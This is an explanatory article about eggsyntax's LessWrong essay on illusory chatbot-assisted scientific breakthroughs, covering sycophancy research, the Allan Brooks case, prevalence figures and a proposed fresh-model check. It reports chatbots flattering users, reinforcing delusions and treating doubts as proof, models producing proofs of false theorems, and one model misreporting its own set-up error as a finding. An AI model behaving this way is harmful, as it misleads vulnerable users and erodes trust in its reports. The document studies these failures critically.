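# "Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real": the warning, the checks it proposes and the responses

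## What the post says and the cases that prompted it

A researcher in AI safety and alignment, writing as eggsyntax, published the short essay *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* on 2 September 2025 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It is for people who have worked on an idea with a chatbot and become convinced that they have made a new and important scientific discovery. Eggsyntax argues that most of them have not, because people who wrongly believe in such a breakthrough far outnumber those who have made one, and most new scientific ideas turn out to be wrong anyway. Eggsyntax therefore advises even confident people to show the idea to an AI model that has never seen it, then test it against a prediction fixed in advance, and only then write it up briefly and ask other people for feedback.

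In the comments under the post, eggsyntax describes the intended reader as someone who is likely to use AI for new scientific work, is probably an outsider to science (an insider would have colleagues to ask), and is open to learning that the idea is wrong. The last condition excludes many people, including some of those described below. After people on Twitter and Reddit mocked the idea of using AI in science, eggsyntax added a note saying they were wrong. eggsyntax argues that scientists already use these systems to brainstorm and design experiments, and that an idea should be judged on its content, regardless of how its author arrived at it.

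A large language model (LLM) is a system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer users as an assistant. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, Justis Mills (2025) explains that a model with only the first stage of training, given the words "chili recipe", might write a recipe or might continue with "chowder recipe, corn recipe", as if completing the menu of a cookery website. A chatbot is an LLM offered for conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Because the second stage of training partly rewards replies that people like, chatbots tend to agree with users or praise them whether or not they are right, which is called sycophancy.

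A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows more confident of a false belief while the chatbot keeps confirming it. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. People use all these terms loosely, and Michigan Public (2026) found "AI delusions" and "spirals" used for anything from an unhealthy emotional attachment to a break with reality.

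### Origins on LessWrong

Mills's essay was also the starting point for eggsyntax's. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, had asked for such an essay, and Mills provided it in July 2025. It deals mainly with chatbots that seem to wake up. They choose a name (often "Nova"), express gratitude for their new identity and tell the user that they share a special bond. Mills argues that a model infers from a user's wording what sort of conversation the user wants, so a leading question gets the kind of answer it suggests.

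Mills's essay discusses research as a corollary. Mills lists a new "framework" for AI alignment, often involving recursion or evolution, as one of the symptoms, and warns that an LLM's praise for a research idea is unrelated to the idea's quality. Mills advises authors whose LLM-assisted posts LessWrong has rejected to rewrite the idea without AI help, starting with a few sentences, and show it to people.

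eggsyntax wrote a companion piece because this left a gap. Nothing that eggsyntax could find was written for people who believed they had made a scientific breakthrough, and researchers were receiving a flood of such claims. The two essays disagree on one practical matter. Mills doubts that any prompt can rescue an LLM's judgement, since a model told to be brutally honest will simply find fault with everything. eggsyntax's first check depends on a careful prompt doing just that job.

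LessWrong also supplied examples. The site has a public page of rejected posts, and eggsyntax sends unconvinced readers there to look for work resembling their own. The moderators' stated reasons for rejection include that the writing seems likely to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap" and that it breaks a rule against text that an LLM wrote or heavily shaped. The first reason is a guess about the author's situation and the second concerns only how the text was produced, so the page could also include sound ideas in machine-written prose. Still, eggsyntax's description of the posts there and on the Reddit forum r/LLMPhysics suggests that many have flaws that can be spotted without an expert. Some add together quantities with entirely different units, such as a "level of meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

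### Allan Brooks

For a full account of how someone gets into this position, eggsyntax links to "Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens", an August 2025 New York Times report by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman about Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three from Cobourg, Ontario. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and more detail is now available in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives his side, and in Anthony Milton's long Toronto Life article, *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

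On 6 May 2025 Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", which ChatGPT called "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages it was telling him that he had "pierced the veil". When Brooks, who had left high school without graduating, objected that he had no education, ChatGPT cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent. These exchanges led to "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time.

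Over the next days, ChatGPT produced claims that the theory solved the knapsack problem (how to pack the most valuable set of items into a limited space) and then that it broke the encryption that protects payments and private communications. Brooks asked for proof and ran Python code that ChatGPT supplied, but he had no training in computing and, according to Milton, did not know what the code was doing. At ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and several cryptographers. One expert answered, sent him some puzzles to crack and then stopped replying. ChatGPT's messages presented the silence as a sign of how serious the discovery was and described surveillance by a security agency as "now probable", and Brooks began checking through his curtains before he went out.

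By his lawyers' count, Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days (19 according to Milton) and asked it for a reality check over 50 times. The complaint alleges that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy". When his brother told him he seemed manic, it cited his requests for peer review as evidence that he was not, so his doubts counted in the theory's favour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools over one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 per cent of the exchanges and flattered him as unique in 91 per cent.

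A second chatbot, Gemini, played a part, but the lawsuit simplifies it. In the complaint, Brooks turns to Gemini, learns that the chances of his discoveries being real are "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and begins to break free of his belief in them. Milton found that Brooks had already tried Gemini once, earlier in the month. It had answered that if the theory were viable, his would be a mind "almost unprecedented in human history", and Brooks carried on. On 24 May, having realised that his earlier prompts were leading, he opened a new Gemini chat, presented the framework as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini then gave the "approaching 0%" answer. For half an hour he carried each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT gave up its defence and apologised.

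Brooks had by chance done something close to eggsyntax's first check more than three months before the post appeared. His experience does not show which part of it worked, because he started a new chat, used neutral wording and asked about error all at once. Gemini's two answers do not strictly contradict each other. The first described what would follow if the theory were true, and Brooks, by then exhausted and frightened, took it as support.

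The quotations from the chats are the best-supported part of this record. The claim that OpenAI knowingly built an addictive and deceptive product is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the company had not filed a defence as of March 2026. OpenAI told Milton that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

Brooks now works for the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences, and some of its other members also believed they had made discoveries. Joe Alary, from Etobicoke, thought he was close to a grand unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He stopped believing this after he showed the work to programmers he had hired, who saw that his files held only meaningless scraps of code. In *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks told The Hustle that he sees three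 kinds of delusion in the group: those built on mathematics and logic, spiritual beliefs, and a sense of persecution.

### Mistaken beliefs and delusions

*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (NR Times, 2026) gives the usual medical definition of a delusion as a fixed false belief that a person holds despite contradictory evidence. Someone who would drop a wrong theory of gravity after a failed experiment is mistaken rather than delusional, and eggsyntax is writing for that person. In the post, eggsyntax offers no diagnosis, reminds readers that world-class scientists have believed false things, and assumes that a bad result can change the reader's mind.

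Brooks fits neither description neatly. His belief was hardly fixed, since he kept looking for contrary evidence and gave up the theory within an hour or so of getting some he trusted. But he had also stopped eating properly and was watching for a black van.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily,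 but staff gave him sedatives against his will. His symptoms faded gradually after he left, and seven months later he was well and working full time.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The support is weak, because a first manic episode in a young adult with no psychiatric history is not unusual in itself, and nobody can say what this man would have come to believe without ChatGPT. To a reader of eggsyntax's post, his stock-market method would have looked like one more amateur breakthrough, but he needed a doctor far more than an experiment.

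### How common it is

The best hospital figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Zachary Bergson and colleagues reviewed the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 7 October 2026). They classed 28 patients (0.013 per cent) as having AI psychosis, and 61 per cent of these were in their first psychotic episode. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used a chatbot, and 29 per cent of them were in their first episode.

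The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64 per cent of the cases, and that it had only rarely set off new ones. The 61 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that most of these people were well before they used a chatbot, since a first episode can be under way before the patient opens ChatGPT. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people in early psychosis badly want an explanation of what is happening to them, which would make a chatbot's ready answers attractive.

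Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the notably sycophantic model that Brooks used. This timing also suggests that the model may have contributed, but more than half of the study period falls after the release, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so the figures cannot separate the model's effect from that of wider use.

The Vanderbilt team searched patient records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and three raters then read the notes, according to the team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. The count therefore misses patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or never wrote the answer down. A Danish team that included Østergaard screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients in a similar way and found 38 with apparent harm from chatbot use. PsyPost, in *AI and mental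 health*, notes that the Danish study has the same weakness and that clinical notes cannot prove that the chatbot caused the decline.

OpenAI's own estimate, from October 2025, is far larger. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI as saying that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". With 800 million weekly users, that makes 560,000 people. The Rainforest Journalism Fund gives the same figure, along with OpenAI's warning that the estimates may change significantly. OpenAI's percentage isn't comparable with Vanderbilt's, because it is a share of chatbot users whose messages look worrying in a particular week, while Vanderbilt's is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years. Some people would also be psychotic or manic in any given week even without chatbots.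 In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, since some patients with psychosis use chatbots a great deal and nobody yet knows how the two are connected.

None of these counts includes the people eggsyntax mainly has in mind, who are in reasonable mental health and wrong about physics. They have no reason to see a psychiatrist, and their messages may not look like an emergency. The Human Line had about 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public, but they are people who came looking for help, so the figure gives little indication of how many did not. In the comments, eggsyntax offers a "wild guess" that LLMs may have increased the number of people who believe they have a breakthrough by an order of magnitude.

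## Why a chatbot's approval is weak evidence

Few people who believe they have made a scientific breakthrough are right, and chatbots praise real breakthroughs and mistaken ones at similar rates. If both are true, a chatbot's praise can raise the probability that a breakthrough is real only slightly, from a very low starting point.

eggsyntax gives no count to support the claim that few of these people are right, only a guess at how much LLMs have added to the number who are wrong. The claim is plausible without a count, because important discoveries are rare and it is easy to come to believe in one. But anyone who wants to put numbers into the argument has to make some of them up.

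### The arithmetic

The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 1 in 1,000 for claimed chatbot-assisted breakthroughs, and that a chatbot praises 95 per cent of the real ones and 80 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 people who think they have a breakthrough, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The chatbot praises 95 of those who are right and 79,920 of those who are wrong. About 0.12 per cent of the people it praises (95 of 80,015) therefore have a real discovery, compared with 0.1 per cent of the whole group.

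A stricter judge might approve 70 per cent of real breakthroughs and 20 per cent of unreal ones (also invented figures). It would approve 70 people who are right and 19,980 who are wrong, so the probability that an approved breakthrough is real would be about 0.35 per cent.

The odds that a claim is true after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, for the flattering chatbot and 3.5 for the stricter judge. Raising odds of 1 to 999 to even would require a ratio of 999. To reach that ratio, even a judge that approved every real breakthrough would have to reject all but about one in a thousand of the unreal ones.

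A reader may have good reason to start from a higher base rate, but that doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so the chatbot's praise deserves no more weight. Someone who thinks eggsyntax is too gloomy, or who has a good record in the field, might start from 10 per cent. The flattering chatbot's praise would then raise the probability to just under 12 per cent.

Asking again doesn't help much either, because the chatbot's answers aren't independent. Allan Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but the same chatbot answered each time from much the same history, so whatever made the first answer wrong was still affecting the later ones. If the answers had been independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, about 40 favourable ones would have been enough to make a 1-in-1,000 claim more likely than not.

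### How training produces flattery

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* traces the flattery to the second stage of training, in which developers show huge numbers of conversations to human raters or other LLMs and adjust the model towards the replies that score well. Where an answer can be checked, as with many mathematics problems, developers can reward correctness instead, and Mills credits this with much of the recent improvement in mathematics. For a question such as whether a new idea is profound, Mills says the reward depends on what makes people click the thumbs-up button. In Mills's experience, an LLM will call any idea good if it rates above 3 out of 10 for coherence.

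Mills presents this as a very good guess, since nobody can fully read what goes on inside a model. Work by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), gives it some direct support by showing that human feedback and the automated scoring models used in training favour persuasive but untruthful replies.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and soon withdrew because it flattered users heavily. Mills mentions an example of GPT-4o agreeing with a user that it was too agreeable. Withdrawing the update did not end the flattery, since Brooks's conversations with GPT-4o about pi began afterward.

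### A simulated conversation

It is tempting to think that only a careless or gullible person would be taken in. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence. The user wants to know which of two views is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

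1. The user states one of the views, choosing at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70 per cent sure of the false view states it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true view and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports a fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
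4. The user updates on the reply, taking it to be impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became 99 per cent sure of the false view at any point.

A fact that supports the false view has a probability of 3/5 if that view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so each one multiplies the odds on the false view by 1.5. Each fact against it divides the odds by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds needs to hear 12 more facts for the false view than against it to become more than 99 per cent confident in it. The odds are then 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1.

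Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot. Their rate rose with sycophancy and was significantly higher even when just a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral, because the bot confirmed whichever view the user had stated first. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer at every setting, so agreeing with users does harm beyond the harm done by false information.

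They then barred the bot from making anything up, but it could still choose which of two true facts to report. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, so both do 36 per cent of the time. In the other 64 per cent of rounds, the bot can truthfully support a user who states the false view. An impartial bot would support that view in only 40 per cent of rounds, which tends to pull the user back towards the truth, whereas support in 64 per cent pulls the user further away. If a user is nearly certain of the false view and keeps stating it, the replies tend to strengthen that belief once more than about 42 per cent of them are sycophantic. As a rough guide to real chatbots, the paper cites measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models. Truthful bots caused fewer spirals than those that could invent facts, but the rate of spirals still rose with sycophancy.

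Warning users helped more than Brooks's case might suggest, but it did not fully solve the problem. Informed users knew that the bot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. They spiralled much less often at every setting, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial bot. At higher rates, the flattery became obvious and users learned to discount it. The bot that selected true facts did more damage to informed users than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

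A simulation like this can show that flattery is enough to mislead a rational user under the stated rules, but not how often it misleads real people, who can also ask friends or read books. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them. The simulation also starts the user at even odds, which is generous for a supposed breakthrough. A user who started at 1 in 1,000 would need 29 more supporting facts than opposing ones to reach 99 per cent confidence. That user would at first state the false view only about once in 1,000 rounds, so a sycophantic bot would mostly confirm their doubts. Real people, however, often talk excitedly about an idea long before they believe it.

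Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should not be surprising that people are too. That is reasonable, although a person who ignores the chatbot altogether would be safer than the ideal reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. Participants worked with an AI agent to discover a hidden rule, and the paper concludes that such conversations can produce beliefs "markedly divergent from reality".

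### What chatbots did in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. Some had answered a survey seeking users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line support group, and several had already told their stories to the press. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion.

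An LLM labelled every message against a list of 28 behaviours, and on a sample of 560 messages its labels agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Nine of the logs, about half, involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. The paper also reports that more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way, but that figure includes messages that summarise what the user has said to show understanding, which isn't always flattery.

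The 37.5 per cent figure shows that extravagant praise was routine in these conversations. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose people whose conversations had gone badly. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often the same chatbots say such things to people whose ideas are good.

The pattern also appears outside support groups. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, describes conversations of roughly 15 to 60 exchanges in which the AI validated claimed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics and computing with words such as "GENIUS" and "this is real". The users began uncertain and became confident that they had explained dark matter or quantum gravity. The AI rarely suggested that they consult a professional.

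Most of the chats in the logs were with GPT-4o, so newer models might do better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took excerpts from 18 of the users' logs and had other models, most of them newer, write the chatbot's next reply at each point. An LLM judge found sycophancy in 62.2 per cent of the original replies and in 9.9 to 37.6 per cent of the new ones, depending on the model.

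Much of this drop comes from how the excerpts were chosen rather than from better models. The researchers had picked them because the original replies were bad, and when they reran GPT-4o on them, its rate was only 35.5 per cent. Compared with that, GPT-5.4's rate of about 21 per cent is a clear but smaller improvement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.6 per cent is no improvement. GPT-5.4 did much better on delusional content, such as endorsing impossible beliefs or claiming to be sentient, which appeared in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's.

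### Asking models to prove false theorems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can be certain that a claim is false. For BrokenMath, Petrov and colleagues took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had an LLM alter them into plausible but false statements, which a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined. One original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task was to prove that it has none. The researchers gave 504 such statements to ten models and counted an answer as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof".

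GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic answers, at 29.0 per cent of the statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2 per cent. Most models gave sycophantic answers more often on problems whose original versions they could not solve. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 21.5 per cent when it could solve the original and 47.7 per cent when it could not. This is a problem for anyone with a truly new theory, because a model is least likely to know the answer to new questions. Telling the models to check the statement before trying to prove it made sycophantic answers less common but did not eliminate them.

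Another experiment more closely resembled the way people build theories with chatbots. The researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have suggested the false theorem earlier, then asked it for a proof. Sycophancy rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Some of the same researchers also work on MathArena, a platform for testing LLMs on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports the platform's results up to that spring, including scores on a harder test called BrokenArXiv, which uses falsified versions of findings from new research papers. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits it cannot prove it. The table shows these scores beside the same models' scores on genuine research questions.

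| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered real questions almost equally well, but GPT-5.4 resisted false statements more than twice as often. A user who has seen a chatbot solve hard problems therefore can't assume it will notice when the user is wrong. This weakness can shrink quickly, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and stronger models have come out since.

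These tests measure how models respond to false statements, but the argument also depends on how they respond to true ones. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, a technical report written partly at the company FLock.io, point out that a model could score perfectly on BrokenArXiv by calling every statement false. They therefore tested a small model on 200 true and 200 false statements. It called 38.5 per cent of the true ones false and 38.0 per cent of the false ones, so its rejections carried no information. After special training, it rejected 79 per cent of the false statements, but also 51.5 per cent of the true ones. It therefore accepted 48.5 per cent of the true statements and about 21 per cent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.3. If its approval were as informative about breakthroughs, it would raise the probability that a claim is real from 0.1 per cent to about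 0.23 per cent.

Larger models can do better when asked to compare two pieces of research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment proposals based on published machine learning papers with copies that had a flaw deliberately introduced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version in 77.9 per cent of pairs, where a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the sound version in both orders. Mills's claim that an LLM's enthusiasm is "totally uncorrelated" with quality is therefore too strong as a description of what current models can judge. But the models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific or more conventional, and weeks of work with a chatbot can give a bad theory plenty of specific detail. Someone asking about their own theory also has no sound version to compare it with, and usually makes clear which answer they want.

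## The first check: asking a model that has not seen the idea

In the first check, the user shows the idea to a model with no earlier conversation, memory or personal settings related to it, and asks in neutral words for an assessment. This is meant to remove cues about which answer the user wants. eggsyntax describes the check as quick and easy, and recommends it to readers who will do only one thing. The post first lists warning signs so that readers can judge whether they need the check.

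### The warning signs

The most useful signs concern the chatbot's behaviour. eggsyntax asks whether an LLM has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns, or with memory or personalisation switched on. In either case, the model has plenty of material for inferring what the user hopes to hear, so its praise is weaker evidence. But a sound theory can also come out of a long chat, so these signs are little help in judging the idea itself. The eight-turn threshold is a rule of thumb, and eggsyntax gives no data for it.

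Another sign is praise for the person rather than the work. The chatbot may call the user brilliant or assure them that they aren't crazy. Most seriously, it may treat the user's scepticism as evidence that the theory is right, as happened with Allan Brooks.

The signs that concern the user and the idea are weaker. They include having no peer-reviewed publications in the field, combining several fields in one theory, coining new terms, and using words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". Every scientist starts out with no publications, and programmers routinely use the word "recursive". A stronger sign is that the LLM wrote the code or the mathematics, because a user who can't read them can't catch the mistakes. eggsyntax also mentions silence from experts, but only as a reason to do the check. That seems right, since researchers who are swamped with claims will ignore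 good and bad ones alike.

Readers who recognise the signs may not act on them. One commenter saw an "eerie overlap" between the list and their own project, and felt crushed and humiliated. They then half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply, because the AI had only helped organise their reasoning, and carried on. They still think such warnings could put off people with sensible ideas.

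### Choosing a model and fixing the weight of its answer

The user should pick a leading model they have never discussed the idea with, ideally through a new account. If they don't use a new account, they should switch off all memory, personalisation and custom instructions. In September 2025 eggsyntax recommended GPT-5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 or both.

A model from a different company is probably safer, although the post does not ask for one. If ChatGPT wrote most of the document, a new ChatGPT account would remove the user's history, but ChatGPT would still be grading its own prose. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and could increase it.

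eggsyntax advises users to decide how much weight to give the model's answer before reading it. The post compares this to an experiment, in which the researcher decides beforehand what each result would mean, and cites the probability rule called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, if praise would raise a person's confidence, criticism must lower it, and the two changes must balance on average.

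The imaginary stricter judge described earlier approves 70 per cent of real breakthroughs and 20 per cent of unreal ones. If a user starts out 10 per cent confident, the judge has a 25 per cent chance of approving (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) and a 75 per cent chance of disapproving. Approval should raise the user's confidence to 28 per cent, and disapproval should lower it to 4 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is the original 10 per cent. A user who would gain confidence from approval but ignore disapproval can therefore expect to end up more confident on average, whether or not the idea is any good.

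### The prompt

The user then attaches a document with the key information and any supporting evidence, and pastes in a prompt that eggsyntax supplies. In it, eggsyntax asks for a careful critical analysis of "the attached project", beginning with a 200-word summary. The model has to assess how valid and novel the project is, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct. Next, eggsyntax points out that many people are doing interesting research with LLMs and that others have been fooled into thinking they are, and asks which is true here. The model must consider several hypotheses throughout, give each a probability at every step, and finish with an email to the author.

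eggsyntax explains only one of these choices. The prompt avoids any suggestion that the project is the user's own, because LLMs often validate such work instead of criticising it. Asking for an email to the author strengthens the impression that the author is somebody else.

The summary lets the user see whether the model has understood the document. Naming both possibilities makes either answer acceptable, whereas "Is this a breakthrough?" encourages praise and "What's wrong with this?" encourages criticism. Asking for probabilities discourages the model from settling on its first hypothesis. A number is also harder to misread than a compliment, though it is no more reliable than the judgement behind it. The question about science or art lets the model give a verdict between good science and nonsense.

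It is unclear how much the disguise helps. One commenter told models about being involved in a grant process, but not about being the applicant. Over a handful of attempts, this seemed to work better than asking directly. eggsyntax suggests describing an idea as something found on the internet, but notes that this doesn't help when the idea develops gradually in conversation.

Research on authorship labels does not settle whether hiding the user's authorship makes a model's assessment less biased. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared statements attributed to a person, to an LLM or to nobody. The differences were small and varied between models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, either label raised agreement by less than one per cent, while DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral and Grok 2 agreed most with unlabelled statements. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026)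 found that models judged insecure code more leniently when they had generated it themselves, but that stating who wrote it made little difference. Neither result covers a user who says "this is my theory", which is the information the prompt conceals. The model may also guess that the user is the author, since few other people would have an unpublished theory.

eggsyntax warns against taking a critical verdict back to the first chatbot, which will probably persuade the user that the criticism is wrong. That chatbot still has the whole conversation that led it to praise the idea. The outcome isn't certain, since ChatGPT eventually accepted Gemini's criticism when Brooks brought it back. eggsyntax suggests asking the new model how to fix the problems it found instead. But a long discussion with the new model would carry the same risk, because its answers would also start to reflect what the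 user wants.

### The trials

eggsyntax had first tried the prompt with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single real case, from someone who had written in about a supposed breakthrough. At a commenter's suggestion, eggsyntax then chose three rejected LessWrong posts, going quickly by rejection tag, title and length, and published extracts from two models' verdicts on each.

Two of the posts did badly. GPT-5 Thinking gave one a low validity rating, though it described the idea as salvageable as a toy model, and Gemini's review found critical flaws in the post's mathematics. Claude described the other as closer to "amateur philosophy of mind" than to scientific theory, and Gemini's assessment was broadly similar.

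The models disagreed about the remaining post, a plan to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking) by combining existing techniques. Claude accepted the individual techniques but saw no reason why this combination would produce general intelligence. GPT-5 Thinking gave a more favorable review, calling it a measured plan with explicit evaluation stages and a way to undo changes. eggsyntax thought these results were fairly reasonable and was glad the models hadn't rejected the plan completely, since on a quick read it was full of jargon but not obvious nonsense. GPT-5's praise is still a little worrying, because it was for how careful the plan looked, and a chatbot can add evaluation stages to any plan.

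Another commenter submitted their own "crank-flavored" draft essay, which argues that ageing is largely a side effect of the body's defences against cancer. They added a request to search online.

| Model | Validity | Novelty | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Valid "to a very large extent" | Limited, mainly in the presentation | High-quality science communication |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Moderate to high, if corrected | Moderate | Theoretical essay |
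| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7/10 | 2/10 | Popular science essay |

Gemini's answer called the essay masterful and compared it with the work of well-known science writers. GPT-5 Thinking took five minutes, and its answer criticised overgeneralised claims. It gave a 55 per cent probability that defences against cancer are a major driver of ageing but not the only one, 40 per cent that they are one important contributor among several, and 5 per cent that the thesis is largely wrong. Claude's answer objected that naked mole rats resist cancer and also live exceptionally long, which doesn't fit a strict trade-off. The commenter thought Claude's answer came closest to their own view.

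The models' verdicts differed less than their tone. Gemini also said that the essay contained no new data or testable hypotheses and that its individual ideas were already known. Its judgment of the essay's novelty was closer to Claude's than GPT-5's was, but a hopeful author could easily miss these criticisms among the compliments. The comparison was uneven because Gemini ran on a fresh account, while GPT-5 could still read the commenter's saved memories. eggsyntax said it was hard to tell how good the responses were without having seen the essay.

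A third person tested GPT-5 Pro on a text of about 200 kilobytes that they called "AI slop". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had begun the text and GPT-5 Pro had revised it repeatedly. When asked to compare it with several other texts, including two widely read essays, GPT-5 Pro ranked it first. The commenter wondered whether the model had guessed the author's identity or was favouring its own writing. When they instead told the model that its job was to filter out spam from cranks, it classified the text as crank work.

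After more cases of this kind, eggsyntax dropped Gemini from the recommended models because it flattered users too readily even with the prompt. Another commenter asked why Grok was missing, saying it did well on benchmarks and was less likely to spare people's feelings. eggsyntax had little experience with Grok and distrusted benchmarks because developers can game them.

### Newer models as judges

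Developers have since replaced all the models in these trials, so the recommendations are out of date. The newer models are much more capable, and the work on flawed research proposals described earlier shows that they can often tell a sound design from a flawed copy. The check is therefore probably more useful than it was in 2025, though current models still have weaknesses that affect it.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

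In an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) found that models did worse on open-ended tasks, including those that involve judgement, than on clearly defined ones such as coding. Assessing a new theory is closer to an open-ended task. That round also produced a false discovery. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. An amateur relying on it could have taken the mistake for a result.

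Epoch also asked AI agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. Its subtitle includes the warning that AI "will claim otherwise".

### The dispute over the check

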